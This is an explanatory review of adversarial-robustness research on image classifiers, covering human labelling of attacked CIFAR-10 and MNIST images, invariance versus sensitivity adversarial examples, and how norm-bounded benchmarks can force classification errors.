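The average person mislabelled about 954 of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the human shortfall of about 10% to invalid images made by the attack, but people also made mistakes on the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. This could mean 25 percentage points, or a quarter of the accuracy on clean images, and the two readings give somewhat different estimates:

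| | 25 percentage points | A quarter of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean versions | 89% | 85% |
| Errors on clean versions | 297 | 396 |
| Errors on attacked versions | 954 | 954 |
| Errors added by the attack | 657 | 558 |
| Share of human error due to the attack | 69% | 58% |

The attack therefore accounts for about 60% to 70% of the human errors. It lowered human accuracy on the test set by about six percentage points, and people already mislabelled three or four percent of the clean images. These are net figures, because people may have mislabelled some clean images and then got the attacked versions right by luck.

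People struggled with some of the clean pictures, probably in part because they are only 32 pixels wide. The model's 2,629 errors also include the roughly 632 test images that it misclassified before any attack (its clean accuracy is 93.68%), so the set contains an unusual number of hard pictures and probably some with questionable labels. Some of the 727 invalid images would probably have failed the rule without an attack, so 28% is better read as the share of the model's errors with a doubtful label than as the share that the attack made invalid.

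### Do the two estimates of 90% support each other?

Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human score of 90.46% is close to the limit their scaling laws predict. They take this as a sign that invalid images, which neither people nor networks can classify correctly, explain both figures. This inference seems to be the weakest part of their argument.

The scaling law predicts how well an enormous model would do against attacks aimed directly at it, while the human score measures how well people do on images designed to fool something else. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not show how people would do if they were the target. Gaziv and colleagues found that robust models are easier to fool than people, but a direct attack on people could still push the human score below 90%.

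Both numbers could also easily have come out a few points lower, as the second scaling formula and the 3% example show, so their match to within one point may be a coincidence. A model may also be able to classify images that people can't read, as with the nearly grey digits at a bound of 0.49. The human study gives good evidence that invalid images exist at 8/255, but much weaker evidence that they set the limit for networks.

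The study has other limits. The three labellers belonged to the research team, knew CIFAR-10 well, and presumably knew the study's purpose. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people are too few, and they put some of the images in a public quiz so that others could contribute. They also checked only the model's errors. When an attack fails to change the model's answer, the same norm ball may still contain images that people would assign to another class. Nobody searched for such images around the other 7,371 test images, so the study can't show how often the model keeps a label that no longer fits the image.

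All the attacks also targeted a single network. Attacks on less robust models have much less effect on what people see, and those models make more errors to begin with, so invalid images should make up a smaller share of their failures. The share will probably grow as models improve and make fewer avoidable errors. It is unknown whether the share is similar for other datasets, although Bartoldson and colleagues found at least one invalid image among those generated by a weaker attack during training.

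### A lecture audience and a disputed attack

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect with a different kind of model. Fort helped design a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which does not need adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. At a lecture at EPFL in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images that an attack had altered within 8/255. The attack changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model's new answers.

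This is an anecdote about two selected images, without a vote count or a comparison with the unaltered pictures. A short list of options also makes it easier to pick the attack's target. The anecdote adds an example from outside adversarial training, but it can't show how often such changes happen.

The note was mainly a response to an attack on the defence. In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported reducing its robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort examined their code and found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Two rounds could therefore change a pixel value by about 16/255, and 20 rounds by up to 160/255. Perturbations that large can make the original image unrecognisable. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December.

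They then corrected the attack and combined their results with a second team's in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), which found that the defence was still weak within the proper bound. AutoAttack alone left it with a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The main obstacle to a stronger attack was the step that combines the layers' predictions, which hid the useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead, averaging the gradients over the defence's random noise, and applied these perturbations to the real model. This reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images each.

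Fort's preliminary figure for CIFAR-100 is above 20%. The two results don't directly conflict, because Fort tested a stronger version of the defence, while Zhang and colleagues used the training code its designers released. Both figures are far below the top CIFAR-100 score of 42.66% on RobustBench.

Fort argues that an attack shouldn't count as successful if it also changes what people see. That is reasonable, but such changes probably can't explain most of this defence's failures. The corrected attack fooled the model on almost nine in ten CIFAR-10 images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images in about 7% of the test set. Zhang and colleagues also found that some of their perturbations were interpretable, such as one that turned a cat towards a dog, while others were not, so recognisable perturbations don't prove that a model is robust.

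### Reading the current leaderboard

Bartoldson and colleagues' model still leads the CIFAR-10 track of RobustBench with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the Bartoldson network. A more specialised attack lowered MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks it second.

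At least one model outside the leaderboard has a higher AutoAttack score. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Progress since 2024 has been slow, and the CIFAR-10 track has no models published after that year.

The leading model scores 74%, which is 81% of the human score of about 90%. With the invalid images removed, the model scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%, so the model reaches 82% of the human score. Invalid images make a perfect score a poor target, but removing them leaves the gap between this model and the people who labelled its errors at about 17 percentage points.

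Invalid images matter more for comparisons between leading models. They account for 7.27 points of the top model's error, while the best models' scores differ by only one or two points. A new model could therefore take the lead by keeping the original labels on images that people would now label differently. A high score also doesn't establish that a model groups images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes this about ImageNet models from RobustBench and recommends testing agreement with people directly.

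A simple precaution is to also report results at a smaller bound. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 95.13% clean accuracy and robust accuracy of 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255. Changes of meaning should be much rarer at 2/255, although nobody seems to have repeated the labelling study at that bound.

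No public benchmark of norm-bounded attacks appears to remove invalid images, and RobustBench still scores models on the full test set. Removing a fixed list of images wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the attack produces different perturbations for each model, and an image that became invalid in one evaluation may stay readable in the next. Someone would have to label the errors again for each model. For Bartoldson and colleagues, this meant each person labeling 2,629 attacked images.

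Human checks are more practical for attacks that alter images in the same way regardless of the model. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, which confirmed that the labels still applied. For norm-bounded attacks, Bartoldson and colleagues propose filtering out invalid images for now and eventually designing attacks that produce only valid ones.

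## What is an invariance adversarial example, and when does a norm ball force one?

Bartoldson and colleagues had people label only the images that their model got wrong. An invariance adversarial example involves the opposite mistake, in which an altered image shows something new but the model's prediction stays the same. These examples are harder to find because an attack that searches for changed predictions misses them.

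### Two definitions and four outcomes

Tramèr and colleagues start with a classifier f, the oracle O, and an input x that f classifies correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y. They write ⊥ for the oracle's garbage class. Another input x′ within distance ε of x is:

- a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- an invariance adversarial example if f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. If a model still classifies it as a 3, the new image is an invariance adversarial example for that model.

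The first definition doesn't mention O(x′), because it assumes that the true label stays the same inside the ball. Without that assumption, there are four possible outcomes for an image that people can still label:

| | The prediction stays the same | The prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| The true label stays the same | Correct answer | Sensitivity adversarial example |
| The true label changes | Invariance adversarial example | Correct only if the new prediction matches the new label |

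The bottom-right cell causes confusion. It includes the deceptive CIFAR-10 images, for which most people agreed with the model's new answer. Under a literal reading of the first definition, these are still sensitivity adversarial examples. The term is more useful if it covers only the top-right cell, where the model has made a mistake.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, described the same two errors in statistical terms. If a slight change to a 3 makes the model answer "8", the model has missed a real 3, which is a false negative, or Type II error. If someone redraws the 3 as an 8 and the model still answers "3", that is a false positive, or Type I error. Most research on adversarial examples had looked only for false negatives.

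### Why the definition needs a distance bound and a garbage class

Without a distance bound, invariance adversarial examples would be trivial to find. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy gets about 100 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong. If it labels a 5 as an 8, that 5 would be an invariance adversarial example for every correctly classified 8, although nobody had altered either image. Tramèr and colleagues added the bound to rule this out. The bound also makes the definition a direct check on robustness training, because it covers mistakes inside the same ball where the classifier is trained to give a constant answer.

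The garbage class is needed because a classifier must return one of its classes even for a flat grey square. If it returns "3", people can't name a digit it should have returned instead. Without the condition O(x′) ≠ ⊥, any perturbation that erased the digit without changing the prediction would count as a successful attack.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks treat very different inputs alike. The researchers adjusted white noise until a network's activations at a chosen layer almost matched those for a photograph, which also gave the noise the photograph's predicted class. People then tried to sort the images into 16 classes. They did little better than chance on images matched at the last layers of ordinary networks, many of which still looked like noise. Adversarial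 training made the images easier to recognise, but not as easy as photographs. Most of the unrecognisable images would not qualify as invariance adversarial examples, though, because they don't show a new object.

### Matching a network's features at any distance

Tramèr and colleagues adapted their definition from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). The original definition has no distance bound, but it requires the new input to reproduce every number in a chosen layer of the network, not just the final label. An ordinary 5 that the model mistakes for an 8 doesn't meet this condition, since its class scores will differ from those of any real 8.

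Inputs with exactly matching scores are hard to find in an ordinary network, because it discards information and can't run in reverse. The paper therefore used a fully invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the image exactly from that list. For a 784-pixel digit, for example, ten of the numbers could serve as class scores, leaving 774 that don't affect the prediction.

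The attack takes the class scores from one image and all the other numbers from a second image, then runs the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image has exactly the first image's scores, so the model gives it the same label with the same confidence, but to a person it looks like the second image. The paper tests this on MNIST, ImageNet and an artificial task with spheres, and reports that the attack could change the visible class of almost any image without affecting the scores.

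The attack works because the unused numbers still contain much of the information people rely on to recognise the class. The paper attributes this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards scores that predict the label but doesn't require them to capture everything in the image that indicates its class.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary ImageNet networks. Their algorithm starts with a source photograph, say of a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, say of a Scottish terrier. At each step it computes the direction to the target, removes the part that would change the model's confidence in "goose", and moves along what remains. A small correction then restores any lost confidence.

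They ran this on about 1,000 source photographs, with five targets each. For a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, the final image differed from the target by 0.008 on average (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1), or about two levels out of 255. The model's confidence in the source class averaged 96% along the straight line from the source to the final image. For a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, the final images were three to four times as far from their targets, but most still closely resembled them, and the average confidence along the line was 93%.

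The final image in the goose example is also a terrier photograph with a faint perturbation that makes the model classify it as "goose". Relative to the terrier, it is an ordinary sensitivity adversarial example. The new finding is the path leading to it, along which the model's confidence in "goose" stays high. By contrast, when Balasubramanian and colleagues followed a straight line from an ordinary photograph to an image attacked so that the model gave it the same class, confidence in that class fell almost to zero along the way.

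### Three simple classifiers

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) used three artificial classifiers to show that robustness against one kind of error is little evidence of robustness against the other. The same five researchers wrote this workshop paper before Tramèr and colleagues' paper.

The simplest example is a classifier that always answers "3". No perturbation can change its prediction, so it has no sensitivity adversarial examples at any radius. But whenever someone turns a 3 into another digit, the result is an invariance adversarial example. With ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. That low accuracy would make the problem obvious, so a more convincing example needs a classifier that does well on ordinary tests.

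The second classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. Perturbations with an ℓ∞ size just below 0.5 rarely change the rounded image, so the classifier is very robust to them. The same rounding could recover a nearly grey digit at a bound of 0.49.

An attacker can draw a different digit within the same bound. Suppose the original is a white 1 on a black background. The attacker adds the missing strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.49 and darkens the original stroke to 0.51. A person sees an evenly grey 4. Rounding deletes the new strokes and restores the old one to full brightness, so the neural network receives the original 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of digits that look quite different to people but become identical after rounding.

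Tang and colleagues explain such failures by comparing the features a classifier uses with those the oracle uses. For example, data might have three features, where the oracle uses the first and second, and a classifier gets every training example right by using the first and third. A sensitivity attack can change the unnecessary third feature, which alters the prediction but not the true label. The classifier also ignores the second feature, so an invariance attack can change the true label without altering the prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) had already shown that one unnecessary feature can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable to sensitivity attacks. Removing unnecessary features doesn't make the classifier use the ones it ignores, and Tang and colleagues suggest it could make invariance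 attacks easier.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Jacobsen and colleagues' third classifier has both problems. Its task comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Each input is a list of 500 numbers that represents a point on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. The task is useful because the true label of every point on the spheres is known exactly, without human labellers.

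A perfect classifier computes a point's distance from the origin and checks whether it is above 1.15. Jacobsen and colleagues computed the distance from only the first 490 of each point's 500 numbers, and set the threshold from training data. Leaving out ten numbers makes little difference for ordinary points. A typical point on the inner sphere has a measured distance of about 0.99, and one on the outer sphere about 1.29. With a threshold halfway between, at about 1.14, the classifier would almost never make a mistake on random points.

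A sensitivity attack can start from any point on the outer sphere. It shrinks the first 490 numbers until the measured distance falls below 1.14, then enlarges the last ten so that the true distance stays at 1.3. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". An invariance attack starts from a point on the inner sphere, leaves the first 490 numbers alone, and enlarges the last ten until the true distance reaches 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the measured distance hasn't changed, so the classifier still labels it "inner".

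Neither attack works from the other sphere:

| Starting point | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sphere | Impossible | Works, at a distance of about 0.70 |
| Outer sphere | Works, at a distance of about 0.47 | Impossible |

The distances are for typical points and a threshold of 1.14. The attacks in the two "impossible" cells would need a point on the inner sphere with a measured distance above 1.14, but the measured distance cannot exceed the true distance of 1. A test that uses only sensitivity attacks would therefore find the classifier perfectly robust on the inner sphere. If most test points came from that sphere, the classifier would look much safer than it is.

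In both successful attacks, the classifier mistakes a point on the outer sphere for one on the inner sphere. The two attacks can produce the same point, since a suitable starting point on the outer sphere is about 0.72 away from the result of the invariance attack. An error is therefore classed as one of sensitivity or invariance based on both the starting point and the misclassified input. Tang and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that either type of attack could replace the other, and reply that the replacement would need a different starting example.

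Jacobsen and colleagues chose the missing numbers by hand, but training can produce the same fault. Tang and colleagues trained a network with 90 hidden units on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1. Ten directions had no effect on its output, because a layer of 90 units can't respond to 100 independent directions. After 64 million training points, the network misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random test points. An attacker could still use the ten ignored directions to move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output.

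Gilmer and colleagues had found sensitivity errors in a larger network, even though it classified all of 20 million random points correctly. They used an attack that kept points on their own sphere, and the errors it found were on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. In 500 dimensions, random testing can miss both kinds of error almost completely.

### Does fixing one error cause the other?

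Making a model less sensitive to one part of its input can also make it less sensitive to another. Suppose a model that multiplies its input by a matrix scales the first of two input numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1. Changing the first number by 0.1 moves the output by 1, but the second has to change by 10 to move it as far. Dividing both multipliers by 10 makes the model less sensitive to the first number, but the second must now change by 100 to move the output by 1.

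Balasubramanian and colleagues call this kind of compromise inescapable for a matrix whose strongest response is much larger than its weakest. But the ratio between the two can change. If both multipliers are 1, neither number has an excessive or negligible effect. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly note that the strongest and weakest responses of a general matrix are independent of each other.

The trade-off between the two errors that Tramèr and colleagues describe therefore comes from requiring a model to give the same answer at every point within a fixed distance of an input, not from classification itself.

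### The label-changing distance

How large the ball can safely be depends on how far away the nearest image of another class is. Tramèr and colleagues define this label-changing distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

In words, ε*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different, recognisable label. Perturbations that only make the image unrecognisable don't count.

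The distance from x to any image with a different label is an upper limit on ε*(x). For example, Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 at an ℓ2 distance of 3.21, so ε*(x) is at most 3.21 for that 7. A useful lower limit is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing that no image within that distance shows another class. ε*(x) also varies from image to image, which makes it difficult to choose one radius for a whole dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digit classes easier to attack than others.

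Suppose that a model answers y everywhere within distance ε of x, and that ε is at least ε*(x). The ball contains an image whose true label is not y, but the model still answers y, so that image is an invariance adversarial example. This argument holds for any network, training method or norm. A certificate of robustness at such a radius is therefore also a proof that the model gives a wrong answer somewhere in the ball.

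Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the distance from x to an image with a different label, and their ball includes its boundary. A ball of radius exactly ε*(x) therefore contains that image, and the radius must be strictly smaller to exclude it. They treat a radius of exactly ε*(x) as safe, which seems inconsistent with these definitions.

### What happens below and above that distance

Choosing a smaller radius avoids the forced error, but it may leave harmless changes outside the ball. Whether it does depends on how well the distance matches the true labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

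dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A single exception makes the distance misaligned, and the spheres have many. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically about 1.84 apart, but a random point on the inner sphere is typically only about 1.64 from either of them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that this is why a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest labelled example, fails on the outer sphere.

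A two-dimensional example shows how misalignment leads to the trade-off. Each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), where a describes the shape of an object and b the brightness of the background. The true label is "cat" if a is greater than 0 and "dog" otherwise, whatever the value of b. In straight-line distance, the nearest dog to the cat at x = (1, 0) is at (0, 0), so ε*(x) = 1. The point (1, 3) is the same cat on a much brighter background, but it is three times as far from x as that dog.

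| Radius | Is the cat at (1, 3) in the ball? | Is the dog at (0, 0) in the ball? | What "cat" throughout the ball means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | No | Correct in the ball, no guarantee at (1, 3) |
| 1.2 | No | Yes | Wrong at (0, 0), no guarantee at (1, 3) |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Correct at (1, 3), wrong at (0, 0) |

No radius includes the brighter cat and leaves out the dog.

At a radius of 0.8, a model can be fully robust and still be too sensitive to the background. Consider a classifier that answers "cat" when a is greater than b/2. Its decision boundary is about 0.89 from (1, 0), just outside the ball. At (1, 3), however, b/2 is 1.5, so it labels the brighter cat a dog. A classifier that uses only the sign of a is equally robust at this radius and labels the brighter cat correctly, so the smaller ball allows the mistake but doesn't force it.

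At a radius of 1.2, any model that meets the robustness requirement must label some dogs as cats. Those dogs take up only about 4% of the disc, so a few random samples could easily miss them, but the requirement applies to every point. The classifier that uses the sign of *a* makes no mistakes, yet it counts as an error on this input under the robust-error formula, because its answer correctly changes from "cat" to "dog" within the ball.

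In this trade-off, a radius of ε*(x) or more guarantees an error in any model that is constant throughout the ball, whereas a smaller radius only leaves some harmless changes untested, and a model may still handle them correctly. Misalignment matters only for the smaller radius. If the distance were perfectly aligned, every input with the same label as x would be closer to x than the nearest input with a different label, and a ball with a radius just below ε*(x) could include them all.

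### An object swap the size of faint noise

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate misalignment with photographs from ImageNet. In one, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. They then added random noise of the same size to the original photograph. The noise is imperceptible, and the picture still shows a goldfinch. In another photograph, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of ℓ2 size 22, and again compared the result with noise of equal size.

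The noise and the object swap can have the same ℓ2 size because the noise is spread across the whole picture and the swap is concentrated in one place. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing every colour value by about 12 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ2 size of 19. So does changing the values in a square of about 44 by 44 pixels by a quarter of their full range, which is enough to replace a small object. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset that contains small objects.

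If a model classifies everything within a distance of 19 as "goldfinch", it must also classify the pineapple that way. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any fixed radius necessarily makes a classifier either sensitive to the noise or invariant to the swap. A radius of 19 or more does force invariance to the swap, but a smaller radius doesn't force sensitivity to the noise, since a classifier could keep its label under the noise and still change it for the pineapple, as people do.

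Jacobsen and colleagues had used a similar example, in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry changed the image slightly less (23.2) than adding imperceptible noise did (24.3). They acknowledge that the true label is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects. All these distances are at least three times the 6.1 that the customary ImageNet bound allows. The examples show that ℓ2 distance is misaligned with what people see, but not that ImageNet benchmarks currently force errors.

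### Is a better distance as hard to build as a perfect classifier?

The trade-off depends on misalignment, so an aligned distance would avoid it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because a solution to either problem can be used to build a solution to the other.

First, suppose someone has an aligned distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, which means ten images for MNIST. They can classify a new digit x by giving it the label of the example nearest to it under that distance. If x is a 3, only the example of a 3 shares its label. By the definition of alignment, that example must be the nearest, so the answer is correct. The same reasoning works for every digit.

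Now suppose we have a perfect classifier f, and let the distance between two inputs be 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Because f is perfect, inputs with the same true label are at distance 0 and inputs with different true labels are at distance 1. This distance is therefore aligned, which completes the proof.

The proof is correct but assumes a very strict condition. An aligned distance must place a thick, slanted 3 closer to every thin, upright 3 than to a 5 that differs from it by only 20 pixels. A distance that does this for every image already determines which images belong to the same class.

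A distance is safe for robustness testing at a given radius if no image of another class lies within that radius, even if some images of the same class lie outside it. In the cat and dog example, suppose the new distance is the larger of the change in a and one fifth of the change in b. The brighter cat at (1, 3) is then 0.6 away from (1, 0), and every dog is still at least 1 away. A ball of radius 0.9 includes the brighter cat and no dogs, which is impossible at any radius with straight-line distance. The new distance is still misaligned, because another cat at (5, 0) is 4 away.

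Building this better distance required only knowing that background brightness matters less than shape. The lemma implies that a perfect distance for a difficult task is hard to build, but partial knowledge can still produce a useful one. Easier tasks can have a simple aligned distance. For the two spheres, one is the difference between two points' distances from the origin, which takes one line of code to compute.

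*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) formalizes the weaker requirement. It defines a threat function, which measures a perturbation by its direction as well as its size. In the ideal version, changing an input into one with a different label always scores more than 1. The correct labelling is therefore robust to every change that scores 1 or less, so learning it doesn't conflict with seeking robustness.

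The same work proves that any classifier that isn't robust in this sense must get some input wrong, because if it gives different labels to two inputs with the same true label, at least one of those labels is incorrect. The ideal threat function depends on knowing the true regions of each class, so the practical problem of finding them remains. Other definitions of robustness are meant to require less information.

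### How the oracle scores on its own test

A classifier that always agrees with the oracle has neither kind of adversarial example, provided that a sensitivity adversarial example must keep its true label, because the classifier's answer changes exactly when the true label does. The trade-off therefore comes from requiring a constant answer within a fixed radius, and a model that matched human judgment would avoid it. However, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method at the time improved resistance to invariance attacks while preserving resistance to sensitivity attacks.

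The oracle would still score badly on a benchmark with too large a radius. It changes its answer inside the ball for every test image with ε*(x) ≤ ε, and the robust-error formula counts each such image as a failure. If these images make up a share p of the test set, the oracle's robust accuracy is at most 1 − p.

A model that scores higher than that must misclassify some perturbed images. If its robust accuracy is R, then for at least a fraction R + p − 1 of the test images, the model's answer stays the same throughout the ball even though the ball contains an image of another class. With a robust accuracy of 90% and label changes possible for 30% of the images, at least 20% of the test images would have an invariance adversarial example within the bound. Researchers can estimate R with attacks and certificates, but to estimate p they must construct label-changing images and show them to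 people.

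## Does robustness training make digit classifiers ignore real changes?

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within fixed norm bounds and asked people to read them. They then tested six classifiers on the images that people read as different digits. The five classifiers built to resist adversarial examples agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, and training against larger perturbations lowered agreement further. The undefended network also missed many of the changes, so robustness training seems to worsen an existing weakness. The experiments are small, and some of the comparisons between models are unreliable. The result for a seventh model, with certified robustness, is much more certain because a proof guaranteed that the model would keep the old label on most digits.

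### Why MNIST?

Jacobsen and colleagues, who reported an earlier version of these experiments, concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for research on adversarial examples. Nearly all its pixels are black or white, and most of its classes are well separated, which isn't true of photographs. But researchers need a very robust model to test whether a model can be too robust, and at the time such models existed only for MNIST. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, proved robustness for 93% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, but only 33% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

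Many researchers therefore considered robustness on MNIST close to solved. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already disputed this in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model resisted ℓ∞ attacks, but that changing a median of four pixels fooled it, compared with nine for an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues raised the opposite concern, that some models were now robust to changes that should have altered their predictions.

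### Turning an 8 into a 3

Human labels are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of altered digits and used it for every model. Their attack never consults a classifier. The ℓ0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, starts with a test digit, say an 8, and works as follows:

1. Collect the training digits of every other class, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
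2. Make many copies of each one, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. People should still see the same digit in each copy.
3. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
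5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Score the candidates with a generative network, which estimates how plausible each one is as a digit of the new class.

The last three steps remove changes that don't help. In the example, a single cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Another combination also works, but it adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom of the 3. Choosing among the clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average.

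The successful images differed from their originals in a median of 25 pixels, or about 3% of the image. Excluding the 1s, the closest pair of different digits Goodfellow found in the dataset differed in 63 pixels. Searching the dataset for close pairs can therefore greatly overestimate how many pixels must change to change the label.

### Fainter changes across the whole digit

The ℓ∞ version is simpler because an ℓ∞ bound doesn't limit how many pixels change, so the attack doesn't need to select clusters. It chooses a target class that tends to give convincing results (a 1 always becomes a 4 or a 7), finds the closest transformed training digit of that class, and moves every pixel towards it by at most ε.

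A small increase in the attack's bound can make a large difference to what people see. On a digit with pure black and white pixels, a bound of 0.3 lets the attack draw new strokes at a brightness of 0.3 and dim old ones to 0.7, so the old strokes are still more than twice as bright. At 0.4, the new strokes reach 0.4 and the old ones fall to 0.6, which makes the two much harder to tell apart.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. A person can make cleverer changes within that bound than the automated attack can, such as brightening the background around an old stroke to 0.4 so that the remains of the stroke, at 0.6, stand out less.

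### What 40 people saw

Forty people each labelled 50 unaltered digits and 50 drawn at random from the altered sets. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Disagreement about an altered digit is therefore almost certainly due to the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of labellers chose the same new digit.

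| Altered images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The first two rates are probably too high for the 70% rule. For the ℓ0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, and they give only 14 changed labels for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3. Yet their table also lists rates of 55% and 21%. Most likely, the higher figures count the most common answer even if fewer than 70% of people chose it. Both papers use that looser rule to select images for testing the models. Under the 70% rule, the rates would be 48% and 14%.

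Forty people each labelled 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 labels for the about 400 images in the table's sets, or about five labels per image on average. One person's answer could therefore decide whether an image passed the 70% rule.

These problems matter much less for the hand-made digits at 0.4, where 44 of 50 labels changed. Sampling error alone would leave the true rate between about 76% and 94%. One of the researchers drew these digits knowing the purpose of the study, but that matters little because other people labelled them. The question is whether the norm ball contains a digit of another class, and a skilled editor is better at finding one. The automated attack's lower rate of 37% shows only that it often failed to find such a digit.

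These rates imply that the oracle's robust accuracy on the usual benchmark would be at most about 12% at ε = 0.4 and about 74% at ε = 0.3. Published models score well above both figures.

### Do the models follow the change?

Tramèr and colleagues tested the models only on altered digits whose label had changed. The undefended model was a ResNet-18. Two others were adversarially trained, one at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 and one at an ℓ2 bound of 2. Another used a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.

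The remaining two came from Schott and colleagues. Their ABS ("analysis by synthesis") model has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, ABS searches for the best match each generative model can produce, then chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white.

All six models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. The table shows how often each model gave the altered digits the same new label that people did. The percentages are consistent with totals of 55, 21 and 37 images.

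| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ at 0.3 | ℓ∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk means that the alteration is larger than the model was designed to resist, or of a different type.

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did in all three columns. The reason is clearest for Binary-ABS, which undoes nearly every change at these two ℓ∞ bounds before the rest of the model receives the image, as the rounding classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues does.

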